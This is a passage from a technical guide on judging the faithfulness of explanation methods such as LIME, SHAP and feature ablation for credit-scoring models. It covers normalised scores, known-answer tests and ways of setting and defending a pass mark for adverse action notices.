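3. Keep the B partial orders with the highest totals and repeat until no features are left.

Zhou and Shah applied beam search to a classifier of film reviews, whose sentences averaged 19 words. They kept 100 partial orders at a time and optimised AOPC minus an averaged form of sufficiency. The table shows their AOPC scores, which include the untouched input, and normalised scores calculated from their results for both metrics.

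| Explainer | AOPC | AOPC, normalised | Averaged sufficiency, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.218 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| Feature ablation | 0.509 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Beam search | 0.740 | 1 | 1 |

An AOPC of 0.55 on this model would normalise to 0.64, between the scores for integrated gradients and SHAP. Feature ablation gets about halfway to the best score found on AOPC but close to it on sufficiency, so with a pass mark of 0.8 on the normalised scale, it would fail on AOPC and pass on sufficiency. The search optimised both metrics together, so the best possible score on either one alone could be slightly higher than the one it found.

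### Normalised AOPC and its different floor

Edin and colleagues use the same kind of search to normalise AOPC, but their floor is the score of the worst possible order, not of a random one:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

This puts every score between 0 and 1 if the search finds the true limits. But 0 no longer means chance, and the score of a random explanation varies from model to model. The table gives that score for three of the paper's small models. The either/or model is the one described above, and the both-needed model requires both features in a pair.

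| Model | Lowest AOPC | Average of random orders | Highest AOPC | Normalised AOPC of a random order, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Either/or | 0.325 | 0.417 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Both needed | 0.65 | 0.833 | 0.925 | 0.67 |

A normalised AOPC of 0.55 is therefore well above chance on the either/or model, slightly above chance on the linear model, and below chance on the model that needs both features. If a vendor's report gives a normalised AOPC, the validator should ask for the score of a random explanation on the same scale.

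Edin and colleagues tested the effect of normalising on twelve language models, eight explainers and five text datasets. They compared rankings before and after with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. For removal in order of importance, explainer rankings hardly changed, with correlations from 0.81 to 0.99. Model rankings changed more, with correlations of about 0.9 on three review datasets, 0.71 on a dataset of sentence pairs and 0.25 on news articles. At 0.25, more than a third of model pairs swapped order.

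The explainers kept their order because explainers scored on the same model and input share the same limits. Normalising subtracts one number from all their scores and divides the results by another, so it can't change their order on that input. It can still change their averages across inputs, because it gives more weight to inputs with a narrow range. A validator who only wants to know which of two explainers is better on her model can usually skip the search, but she needs it to apply one pass mark to several models.

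Some differences between models remained after normalising. On long restaurant and business reviews, the best explainer got 0.75 for one model and 0.44 for another. Edin and colleagues suspect that the lower-scoring model doesn't process information the way current explainers assume, but they haven't tested this.

### A ceiling set by assumption

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, use random explanations as the baseline and assume the best possible score instead of searching for it. They mask more and more of the words that an explanation ranks highest, recalculate the ranking at each step, and track how the model's performance declines. The score is the area between this curve and the curve for masking random words, divided by the area that an ideal explanation would get. They assume that an ideal explanation would immediately reduce performance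 to its level with every word masked.

On a dataset of film reviews, several explainers scored above 100%, including beam search at 187% and feature ablation at 171%. Feature ablation's score dropped to 55% when Madsen and colleagues ignored the signs of its values. The signs separate the words that support the correct answer from those that oppose it. If the evaluator masks the supporting words first, the remaining words push the model towards the wrong answer, so it does worse than it would with no words at all. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumed ceiling was too low for these explanations, and they also publish the scores without normalising.

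A score above 100% reveals that the ceiling is too low, but the error is hidden if the ceiling is still above the explanation's score. Beam search can cause the same problem, because it may discard the start of the best order too early. Madsen and colleagues found that feature ablation occasionally beat beam search. Any order that the search finds is achievable, so the estimated ceiling can be too low but not too high, and any error in it makes the normalised score too high. In the example with a floor of 0.10 and a ceiling of 0.56, if the search had missed an order scoring 0.70, the correct normalised score would be 0.75 instead of 0.98.

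To guard against this, Edin and colleagues start with a beam size of 1 and double it until the limits stay the same for two rounds in a row. The validator should also compare the result with the score of every real explainer she has, and use the highest of these scores as the ceiling.

### What the search costs and what it might exploit

Beam search with a beam size of B takes up to B × N² model runs for a text with N features. Edin and colleagues found that a beam size of 5 was enough for most of their datasets. At that size, the search took about a minute for a text with 100 features and ten minutes for one with 512, using a 110-million-parameter language model on a powerful graphics processor. The news articles needed a beam size of 1,000, even though they were shorter than many of the reviews, so a typical article of 37 words would take up to 1.4 million runs. Edin and colleagues suggest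 that some words affect the output only when they are removed together, which a narrow search would miss. The limits don't depend on the explainer, so the validator can reuse them for every explainer she tests on the same inputs.

A more serious objection is that a search optimises the metric even where the metric is flawed. It might find an order that scores well only because it creates strange inputs on which the model behaves erratically. This would raise the ceiling and lower the normalised scores of sensible explanations. With a floor of 0.10, a score of 0.55 normalises to 0.90 if the best sensible explanation scores 0.60, but to 0.56 if the search finds a meaningless order that scores 0.90.

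Zhou and Shah tested whether the search had relied on quirks of particular word combinations, in which case small changes to its ranking should have destroyed its advantage. When they added random noise to the ranks, the search result's scores worsened slightly faster than those of the other explanations on some metrics, but it still had the best AOPC under heavy noise. It also did well on a metric it hadn't optimised, the share of words the evaluator must remove before the predicted class changes (25%, compared with 28% for LIME and 72% for random explanations). These results are reassuring, but they come from one classifier of short texts. A validator can repeat the noise test on her own model and check whether the best order passes through combinations of values that no real applicant could have.

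Zhou and Shah go further and ask why anyone who accepts the metric would use LIME or SHAP instead of the search result. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, similarly train attributions to score well when features are inserted and deleted. Such explanations may be good, and Møller and colleagues report that theirs also do well on other metrics. But an explainer that optimises the validator's metric will get close to the best possible score, so she needs a different test to judge it.

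Comparing a score with the floor can reveal some manipulation that isn't visible in the raw score. In the wrapper attack by Hsia and colleagues, LIME's raw score more than doubled, but the floor, which is the score for random words, rose even further. With the metric's maximum of 1 as the ceiling, LIME's normalised score fell from 0.40 to 0.22.

### When the floor and ceiling nearly meet

If the floor is 0.54 and the ceiling is 0.56, a raw score of 0.55 normalises to 0.50. Sampling noise could easily change the raw score by 0.01, which would move the normalised score to 0 or 1. The gap between floor and ceiling can be this small when the model hardly responds to the input, or when every feature matters about equally, so that no order is much better than another. In an extreme case, Eiras-Franco and colleagues found that the scores of all possible explanations on the ten-feature dataset had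 a standard deviation of 0.191 for the trained network and only 0.001 for an untrained one.

A few such inputs can dominate an average. Suppose a validator scores the explanations for two applicants:

| | Floor | Ceiling | Score | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Applicant 2 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.28 | −1.00 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.39 | |

The two normalised scores average −0.10, which suggests that the explainer is worse than chance. If she averages the floors, ceilings and raw scores before normalising, she gets 0.19/0.26, or 0.73. The second method is more stable, but it gives little weight to applicants with a narrow range, so it could hide a group whose explanations are consistently poor. She should choose a method before seeing any scores, set a minimum gap between floor and ceiling for normalising an individual score, and report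 how many applicants fall below it.

The floor and ceiling are also valid for only one replacement value, because changing that value can change how the explainers rank. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) also argues that this happens with insertion and deletion metrics. A validator who requires an explainer to pass with several replacement values has to measure the floor and ceiling for each one.

A normalised score can be high even when the ceiling is low. On the four-feature model, where the ceiling is 0.58, a faithfulness correlation of 0.55 over pairs normalises to 0.95. But even the best list accounts for only a third of the variation in the drops (0.58 squared), so an applicant would learn little from it about what happens when two factors change together. The validator should report the ceiling next to the normalised score, and consider a different kind of explanation if the ceiling is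 too low for the notice's purpose.

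## Comparing with other explainers and with known answers

A validator can also compare her explainer's score with the scores of other explainers on the same model to see which does better on her metric. Or she can run her explainer on a test model whose correct attributions she already knows, to check whether it finds them.

### Three explainers on 32 datasets

In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation on 32 classification datasets with between 4 and 1,776 features. For each dataset they trained a logistic regression and two models built from decision trees (a random forest and XGBoost). They separated the test cases that all three models classified correctly from those that all three got wrong, and explained up to five cases per class from each group.

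They then sorted the results into ten bins by the model's F1 score, a common measure of predictive performance. With ten bins and two groups, each explainer has 20 average scores on each metric. Two of their metrics, the Faithfulness Estimate and selectivity, measure faithfulness. Selectivity is computed by removing features in order of importance. It ranges from 0 to 1, and lower values are better. Pereira and colleagues reversed the sign of the Faithfulness Estimate so that lower would be better on every metric. The table restores the usual sign.

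| Explainer | Faithfulness Estimate, lowest to highest average | Selectivity, lowest to highest average |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.79 to 0.99 | 0.28 to 0.64 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.21 to 0.57 | 0.29 to 0.63 |
| LIME | −0.10 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.63 |

A Faithfulness Estimate of 0.55 would beat every LIME average and all but two of the Kernel SHAP averages, but fall below every feature ablation average. A reader would therefore think 0.55 was excellent after seeing only Kernel SHAP scores, but a failure after seeing only ablation scores.

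Pereira and colleagues suggest that ablation scores highest because the explainer and the metric perturb the input in similar ways. If they perturbed it identically, ablation would automatically score 1. Its averages are lower, so some detail probably differed, but its lead still isn't evidence that it explains these models better.

The lead almost disappears on selectivity. Within any one bin and group, the three explainers' scores differ by at most 0.041, while the same explainer's average differs by up to 0.35 between bins. Kernel SHAP has a better Faithfulness Estimate than LIME in 19 of the 20 comparisons, but LIME has better selectivity in 14 of them, usually by a tiny margin. The three explainers may be about equally good at ranking features, or selectivity may hardly depend on the explanation. The benchmark doesn't include a random explainer, which would have helped to settle this.

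LIME's low scores on the Faithfulness Estimate may also be due more to its settings than to the method itself. Pereira and colleagues gave it 200 altered inputs per case and a kernel width of 0.1, which controls how quickly an altered input loses weight with distance from the original. With the usual Gaussian formula, exp(−distance²/(2 × width²)), an altered input at a distance of 0.5 gets about four millionths of the weight of one at a distance of 0. LIME may therefore have relied on very few of the 200. The output of a tree-based model also changes only when a feature crosses a threshold, so very close to the original there may be no change for LIME to fit. Pereira and colleagues limit their criticism of LIME to the kernel settings they tested.

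The same problem affects much of the research on tabular data. *Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data* (Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) reviews 65 studies and warns that a result may be due to the evaluation method instead of the quality of the explanation. A published average faithfulness score for Kernel SHAP is therefore a poor pass mark for another lender's Kernel SHAP, which may use different settings on a different model.

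### The best of three may still be poor

The top-ranked explainer in a comparison can still score close to chance. Suppose random explanations average 0.50 on some model, the best possible explanation scores 0.90, and three explainers score 0.52, 0.55 and 0.58. The highest of the three is only a fifth of the way from chance to the best possible score. A rank also depends on which explainers are included, so a vendor could move its own from second place to first by leaving out the one that scored higher.

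Scores from other explainers are more useful for rejecting an explainer than for accepting one. If another explainer scores 0.85 on the same model and metric, the vendor of the explainer that scored 0.58 can't claim that the model is too complicated for anything better. The validator should first check that the higher score isn't due to a match between explainer and metric, as it was for ablation.

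Some researchers compare the attributions themselves instead of their scores. They treat one explainer, often SHAP, as a trusted reference and measure how closely the others agree with it. The catalogue from DFKI repeats a warning that this may spread the reference's biases. For example, if two explainers both replace income with zero, both may exaggerate its importance and agree only because they use the same replacement value.

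### Linear models have several correct answers

Lundberg and Lee observe that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. A linear model is an obvious choice for a known-answer test because anyone can read its weights, though the weights are not the only correct attributions. The model in this table adds up three factors to get an applicant's log-odds of default.

| Factor | Applicant's value | Average value | Weight | Weight × value | Weight × distance from average |
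|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.30 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Loan term (months) | 60 | 54 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.30 |
| Late payments | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.50 |

The weights put the debt ratio first, and an explainer based on gradients would do the same. Feature ablation with a replacement value of zero gives weight × value, which puts the loan term first. Shapley values that compare the applicant with the average are shown in the last column, and they put late payments first. All three describe the model correctly, but they measure different things. We should expect this if, as Shanklin and colleagues argue, the general idea of faithfulness leaves such choices open.

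A known-answer test that uses the wrong column will fail a correct explainer. *InstaSHAP* (2025) calls gradient-like tests of SHAP "ill-posed" because SHAP isn't meant to measure how steeply the output responds to each feature. The OpenXAI benchmark nevertheless uses a logistic regression's weights as the correct answer for every applicant. That test would mark an explainer wrong on the top factor even if it gave the exact Shapley values in the table.

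In *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021) used a different set of correct attributions for each input. They trained logistic regression and naive Bayes models on 20 datasets. In both types of model, the log-odds are a sum with one term per feature. In logistic regression, that term is the feature's weight times its value. They compared these terms, which they treated as correct, with the attributions from LIME, SHAP and a method that replaces each feature with values from other rows.

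Even on these simple models, LIME's and SHAP's attributions sometimes had a small or negative rank correlation with the correct ones. On most datasets, at least one of the three explainers averaged more than 0.4, where the correct attributions would score 1. The best explainer depended on the similarity measure. The replacement method came first on rank correlation, and LIME on two measures that also account for the attributions' sizes.

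Data preparation also had a large effect, especially for logistic regression. The choice of known answer may be part of the reason. If the validator shifts every feature to an average of 0, the last two columns of the table become identical. Without that shift, SHAP can look wrong only because it measures from the average while the test measures from zero.

Linear models are also an easy test because their features don't interact. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) proves that when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, LIME's attribution for a feature depends only on that feature's own function. A feature the model ignores gets no weight. Passing a test on such a model therefore doesn't show how an explainer handles interactions, such as a penalty that applies only when two factors are both bad.

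### Planting features in synthetic data

Synthetic data can include interactions because the researcher writes the rules that connect the features to the labels. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026), for example, uses the XAI-Bench benchmark with three kinds of rule: a weighted sum, a sum of more complicated curves, and a function that jumps at thresholds. The correct importances are available for every row, and the paper scores random importances alongside LIME and SHAP.

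Moustafa, in *A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods*, goes further by dividing the rows of each dataset into groups and labeling each group with a different rule. Each dataset has 10,000 rows and 48 features, and each rule uses between one and ten of those features. Moustafa records which features decided each label. An explanation scores well if it finds the features in the rule, ranks them correctly and leaves out the others.

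These records show what determined the labels, but a model trained on the data may have learned something else. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, therefore distinguish the truth about the data from the truth about the model. Suppose the planted rule uses only debt, but debt and credit card spending rise and fall together. A model could predict the labels well by weighting the two equally. An explainer that reports equal importance for both would be right about the model but fail the test.

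Cai, Ardoin and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that standard machine-learning theory doesn't guarantee that a model will use every relevant feature. They use this to explain why many popular explainers did no better than random on a retraining metric. The retrained model could still learn from informative features that the original model had ignored, and from features with large negative attributions, which stay in the data because they rank last.

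A validator can avoid the gap by writing the test model by hand instead of training one. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues object that rule-based test models only work for explainers that need just the model's inputs and outputs. LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation need only those, so the objection doesn't apply to tests of them.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues prefer to train a model and get the correct answer from its behaviour. They remove one component of a synthetic input, such as a bird's wings, and record how far the output falls. Because they control how the data are made, they can remove a component without producing an unnatural input. But their formula is the same as feature ablation's, so it favours ablation, just as the Faithfulness Estimate does. It also assigns zero importance to both features in the A-or-B model.

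### When features move together

Correlated features complicate the comparison even when the validator knows exactly how the model works. Suppose a model outputs an applicant's debt, measured from the average, and ignores card spending. The two features have a correlation of 0.9, and the applicant is 2 above average on both.

One way to calculate Shapley values replaces a missing feature with values from other applicants, regardless of the remaining features. This gives debt a value of 2 and spending a value of 0. Another way estimates the missing feature from the remaining ones. If we know only the applicant's spending, we expect her debt to be 1.8 above average (0.9 × 2). Spending therefore adds 1.8 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, for an average of 0.9. Debt adds 2 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, for an average of 1.1.

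The second list gives almost half the credit to a feature the model never uses. It could still be useful to someone who wants to know what can be inferred about the applicant's likely score from her data. The first list is the right one for an adverse action notice, which must list factors the lender actually scored. A validator who plants correlated features has to choose between these two kinds of list before she can say what the correct answer is.

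### Mosaics of text

Mosaics like those Fresz and colleagues made from photographs also work for text, though they show only where the evidence should be. *TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues, 2024) joined sentences from different classes into one text, such as two negative and two positive film reviews in random order. It used only sentences that the model classified correctly. When the explainer is run for the negative class, its positive attributions should fall on the negative reviews and its negative attributions on the positive ones.

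The TextFocus score is the share of the total attribution that falls in the right place. The totals ignore signs, and each sentence's attributions are first divided by its length. Suppose a four-word negative review has positive attributions totalling 0.8 and negative ones totalling 0.2, while an eight-word positive review has positive attributions totalling 0.4 and negative ones totalling 1.2. Dividing by length gives 0.20 and 0.05 for the negative review, and 0.05 and 0.15 for the positive one. The positive attributions in the negative review and the negative attributions in the positive review are in the right place, so the score is (0.20 + 0.15)/0.45, or 0.78.

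Mariotti and colleagues tested six explainers on three versions of a small language model, each trained on a different dataset.

| Explainer | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Emotions in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| LIME | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Gradient, gradient × activation, DeepLIFT, Gradient SHAP | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

They also ran integrated gradients on a model with random parameters to find out what an uninformative score looks like. The scores averaged 0.51, compared with 0.91 for the trained model, so a TextFocus score of 0.55 would be close to chance. The two groups of explainers also score far enough apart that any pass mark from 0.6 to 0.8 would accept the same two explainers and reject the same four.

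The four low scores don't all mean the same thing. A plain gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a small change, so it may be unsuited to this test without being wrong. A mismatch with the test is less likely to explain the low scores of DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP, because they are supposed to divide the output among the words. Their attributions are meant to add up to the difference between the output for the text and the output for a neutral input, and Mariotti and colleagues used this total to check the calculations. Given the low scores, attributions can evidently add up to the right total even when they are assigned to the wrong words.

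As with the image mosaics, a high score supports only a modest claim, because an explainer that picked random words within the right sentences could score 1. A mostly positive review may also contain some criticism, so a correct explanation can lose points for finding it. It is also not obvious how to make a mosaic from loan applicants, since combining half of one applicant's data with half of another's simply describes a third applicant.

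### From a known answer to a pass mark

Known answers can also show how many mistakes a given score corresponds to. Moustafa checked a scoring method by adding errors to the correct answers, from 0% to 100%, and confirming that the score fell steadily. A validator can do the same with her own metric and record the score at each error level.

Suppose she writes a test model with eight factors that don't interact. Replacing them one at a time lowers the applicant's risk score by 0.08, 0.07 and so on down to 0.01. Each notice names three factors as reasons, and its comprehensiveness is how far the risk score falls when all three are replaced. The correct notice scores 0.21, which she uses as the ceiling for normalising, and random notices average 0.135, which she uses as the floor. There are only 56 possible notices, so she can score them all.

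| Wrong reasons | Possible notices | Average normalised score | Lowest to highest | Notices that score at least 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 15 | 0.47 | 0.07 to 0.87 | 6 |
| 2 | 30 | −0.07 | −0.60 to 0.47 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | −0.60 | −1.00 to −0.20 | 0 |

On this model, a pass mark of 0.55 rejects every notice with two or more wrong reasons but accepts 6 of the 15 notices with only one. Those six have the less serious mistakes, such as naming the fourth most important factor instead of the third. A pass mark of 0.9 would accept only the correct notice. Her choice should depend on how much a wrong reason would harm the applicant and the lender.

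The figures would change if the factors interacted or if one outweighed the rest, so she should repeat the exercise on several test models that resemble the lender's in the number of factors and the kinds of interaction. She can also use real applicants' records as inputs and invent only the model, which keeps the correlations between factors realistic. She can then run the explainer itself on the same test models, with the lender's settings, to see how many wrong reasons it produces.

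Even then, the results may not carry over to the lender's model. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which tests explainers on synthetic tables, cautions that its tasks are deliberately structured and that results may differ on real data. It used only one type of neural network and warns that tree-based models may also give different results. An explainer that can't find three planted reasons in a simple model is unlikely to do better on a complicated one, but one that finds them still has to be tested on the model the lender uses.

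### Evaluating without known answers

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, argue that evaluators should give up on both known answers and metrics that change the input. They propose three principles:

- The evaluation should allow the best explanation to differ from one input to another.
- It should allow the best explanation to differ from one model to another.
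- It should not depend on how the model behaves on inputs unlike the real data.

They argue that known answers break the first two principles. Benchmarks that use a linear model's weights as the known answer compare every applicant's explanation with the same list. If the comparison uses only the weights' order and sign, a model with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 gets the same results as one with 0.99 and 0.01, although the second depends almost entirely on one feature. Metrics that change the input break the third principle, and also tend to favour explainers that change the input in the same way.

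The results for feature ablation show that the last complaint is well founded. The case against known answers is weaker. Weight × value differs from one applicant to the next, and Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues were already using it in 2021. A comparison that accounts for the sizes of the attributions would also separate the two models. Both complaints against known answers concern particular ways of using them, so a validator can avoid these problems and still use known answers.

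Rawal and colleagues propose an alternative, AXE, that never runs the model on an altered input. AXE takes the top few features in an explanation and finds the real cases most similar to the explained case on those features alone. It then uses the model's outputs for these neighbours to predict the model's output for the explained case. The score is the share of cases where this prediction is right.

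Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on models that discriminate by race or sex but are built so that LIME or SHAP names a harmless feature instead. In all ten comparisons, AXE scored the accurate explanations above the misleading ones. PGI, which adds noise to the important features, failed in three of the ten, and PGU, which adds noise to the others, failed in seven. This is good evidence that AXE can catch a kind of deception that other metrics miss. But Rawal and colleagues could tell which explanations were accurate only because they knew which feature each model used, so they needed known answers to validate AXE, even though the metric is meant to work without them.

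AXE also measures whether a feature predicts the model's output, not whether the model uses it. Suppose a lender's records contain both monthly and annual income, and the model looks only at annual income. The same applicants are neighbours on either feature, so naming monthly income as the explanation gets the same AXE score as naming annual income. Real features are rarely perfect copies, but the experiment shows a similar effect. On a dataset about crime in US communities, explanations that named features the model ignored still scored between 0.76 and 0.79.

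The weakness matters most for the deception that AXE is meant to catch. If a model relies on race and the explanation names a postcode that nearly determines race, AXE could give the explanation a near-perfect score. The postcode might be good enough for someone who only wants to predict what the model will do with ordinary applicants, but it would not be acceptable in an adverse action notice, because the model didn't use it to score the applicant. A validator could test for this weakness by planting a close copy of a feature in a test model and checking whether the metric distinguishes between the two.

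## Setting a pass mark and defending it

The validator now has a metric she trusts, a floor and a ceiling for her model, and the explainer's results on known-answer tests. She still has to choose a pass mark and be able to tell a regulator, a vendor or her own managers why it isn't higher or lower. She could justify it by convention, the scores of other explainers, a required share of the distance from floor to ceiling, expert judgement, or the harm from wrongly passing or wrongly failing an explainer. These are listed roughly from weakest to strongest, and each relies on an assumption that could be wrong.

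### Quality bands in software documentation

The easiest defence of a pass mark is that other people use it. CrucibleXAI, a software library for explaining models, sorts infidelity scores into five bands. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual falls in a model's output.

| Infidelity | Label |
|---|---|
| 0.00 to 0.02 | Excellent |
| 0.02 to 0.05 | Good |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | Acceptable |
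| 0.10 to 0.20 | Poor |
| Above 0.20 | Very poor |

Fixed bands can't suit every model, because infidelity depends on the scale of the output. Suppose a credit model's predicted probability never moves by more than 0.1, whatever the evaluator changes. An explanation that attributes 0 to every feature then has an infidelity of at most 0.01, which counts as excellent. For a model that outputs log-odds, an explanation that predicts a fall of 3.5 when the actual fall is 4 has a squared error of 0.25, which counts as very poor.

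CrucibleXAI also recommends an R² above 0.8 for LIME, where R² is the share of the variation in the model's output that LIME's linear model accounts for. No LIME explanation can reach that figure on some models, such as the four-feature model from the first section, in which either of the first two features can stand in for the other. If all 16 combinations of features count equally, the best possible linear model has an R² of 0.76, so the rule would reject every LIME explanation of this model.

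CrucibleXAI's faithfulness score is a correlation, and the library's documentation labels a score of 0.87 "Good" without giving a cut-off or a reason. To calculate the score, the library removes features one after another, most important first, and correlates their rank with the change in the output. The worked example implies that each change is measured from the original output. If so, on a model where every removal lowers the output further, the change grows at each step whatever the order, so the rank correlation is 1 for every explanation, including one that ranks the features backwards.

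The *crucible xai* page on Hex, the registry that distributes the library, shows only 322 downloads in total, so few other validators would recognise these bands. SMX, a package for models of spectral data, returns a "qualitative level" with its score, according to its *Faithfulness evaluation*. The function behind it defaults to 100 random rankings. If SMX bases the level on a comparison with those rankings, the label at least depends on the user's own model.

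The best-known bands of this kind are for kappa, which measures how far two people agree when they sort the same cases into categories:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

This score is normalised so that chance agreement is 0 and perfect agreement is 1. In *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, Landis and Koch (1977) labelled values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", so 0.55 would be moderate. They called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists judged how likely patients were to have multiple sclerosis. The neurologists gave the same answer for 64 of 149 patients in Winnipeg, or 43%, when chance would have produced 28%. The resulting kappa of 0.21 is on the border between "slight" and "fair", although nothing about the diagnoses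 changes at that border.

A handbook chapter from AgreeStat says that standards of quality should vary between fields, and that those for kappa have generally come from accumulated experience. The University of York's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* says that how much agreement is enough depends on how the assessment will be used. A validator who borrows a band for faithfulness scores can't justify it on either basis, because few people have experience with the band and whoever wrote it didn't know what her explanations were for.

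### Better than chance or better than the current explainer

A pass mark based on other scores at least comes from the validator's own model. The lowest such standard requires the explainer to beat random explanations. This is a sensible minimum, because an explainer that fails has shown no sign of carrying information about the model. But with enough applicants, almost any explainer that carries any information about the model will pass. With eight features and 1,000 applicants, even an average correlation of 0.03 would be 2.5 standard deviations above chance, although explanations that weak would be useless in practice.

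A lender might instead require a new explainer to score higher than the one it already uses. A higher score is a good reason to switch, because applicants will get better explanations. But it justifies approving the new explainer only if the old one was acceptable, which a lender can't know if it never tested the old one.

Requiring the new explainer to be "about as good" is riskier. If the lender tolerates a loss of 0.05 at each replacement, four replacements can lower the score from 0.80 to 0.60, even though each loss looks harmless on its own. The lender can prevent this by comparing every new explainer with the original, on the same model and inputs.

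### A required share of the distance from floor to ceiling

A pass mark of 0.5 on the normalised scale requires the explainer to score at least halfway between chance and the best possible score. Its advantage over a raw pass mark is that the same rule can apply to models with different chance and best possible scores.

Medical researchers use a similar rule in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. They estimate from earlier trials how much better the existing drug is than a placebo, then decide how much of that benefit the new drug may lose. If the existing drug prevents 10 deaths per 100 patients and the researchers will accept losing up to half of that, the margin is 5 deaths per 100 patients. To succeed, the trial has to rule out a larger loss. The placebo corresponds to the floor, and the existing drug to the ceiling.

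The comparison with drugs doesn't settle what share to require. Doctors can weigh half of a drug's benefit against a new drug's advantages, such as milder side effects, because they can express that half as a number of deaths. The validator can't make a similar judgment about half the distance between the floor and the ceiling until she works out what readers lose at that score. She also has to say what they get in return, since the ceiling may not be a practical alternative if it takes hours of searching to reach.

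Notices with the same score can also leave out factors of different importance. In the previous section's test model, eight factors contribute from 0.08 down to 0.01 to an applicant's risk score, and a notice names three of them. A notice that names the first, second and sixth most important factors has a normalised score of 0.60, and so does one that names the second, third and fourth, although it leaves out the most important factor. No notice scores between 0.47 and 0.60, so pass marks of 0.5 and 0.6 accept the same seven notices, and there is no reason to prefer one over the other on this model.

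### Asking experts how many mistakes are acceptable

Examiners distinguish two kinds of standard for deciding who passes. Under a norm-referenced standard, a fixed share of candidates fails, such as the bottom tenth, however well they did. Under a criterion-referenced standard, everyone below a stated level fails, regardless of the number.

Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, use a norm-referenced standard for faithfulness. Their system, REX, withholds a prediction and its explanation when the explanation's estimated quality is below a threshold, and leaves the decision to a person. For tests on five datasets, they labelled the least faithful 10% of explanations as low quality, along with those that were unstable or implausible. They report similar results with other percentages, and the rule is reasonable for comparing ways to find the worst explanations.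 But a lender that used the same faithfulness rule as its pass mark would accept nine-tenths of its explanations and reject the rest, whether they were all excellent or all misleading.

Stradiotti and colleagues suggest two ways to set REX's threshold. The first rejects as many cases as people have time to handle, so a lender could lower its standard by employing fewer loan officers. The second matches the rejection rate to the share of low-quality explanations in the training data. That share depends on how the explanations were labelled, so if a rule labelled 10% of them low-quality, the threshold would be set to reject 10% of cases.

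A criterion-referenced pass mark needs someone to say what level is enough. Professional licensing exams often use the Angoff method, named after the American psychometrician William Angoff:

1. The examiners recruit a panel of people who know the work the exam is for.
2. The panel agrees on a description of a borderline candidate, someone who only just deserves to pass.
3. For each question, each panellist estimates the probability that a borderline candidate would answer correctly.
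4. The examiners add up each panellist's probabilities, which gives the score that she expects from a borderline candidate.
5. They average these scores across the panel. The panellists may then discuss their differences, look at real candidates' results and estimate again.

To apply this method from educational testing to explanations, a validator could replace the exam questions with known-answer cases, and the borderline candidate with an explainer that is only just good enough for adverse action notices. Suppose three panellists estimate how often such an explainer would correctly name the main reason in five kinds of case.

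| Kind of case | Loan officer | Compliance lawyer | Consumer advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Two factors are close | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Two factors interact | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Two factors are correlated | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Ten factors have similar weights | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Total out of 5 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.8 |

The average is 3.8 out of 5, so the explainer would have to name the main reason correctly in 76% of the cases in a test set with equal numbers of the five kinds. This pass mark applies to the share of correct answers, not to a faithfulness score.

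The panel decides only how many mistakes to tolerate. Its members don't have to judge whether an explanation is faithful, which Jacovi and Goldberg argue people can't do, because the known answers already show this. Asking people to rate real explanations would produce a different kind of standard. Stradiotti and colleagues had people rate 1,050 explanations of a model that predicts whether a shot in football will become a goal, and treated an average rating below 3 out of 5 as low quality. Raters marked an average of 1.8 features as wrong in the low-quality explanations and 0.7 in the others, but "wrong" meant that the explanation didn't match the rater's own view of the shot. If the model relied on something that football fans consider irrelevant, an explanation that correctly reported this could fail.

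Michael Kane, another psychometrician, described in the 1990s how to validate a passing score. He separated the passing score, which is a number on the exam's scale, from the performance standard, which describes what counts as adequate. The examiners have to show that the number corresponds to the description and that the description suits the decision. Kane's account calls for three kinds of evidence:

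- **Procedural:** the panel was suitable and understood its task.
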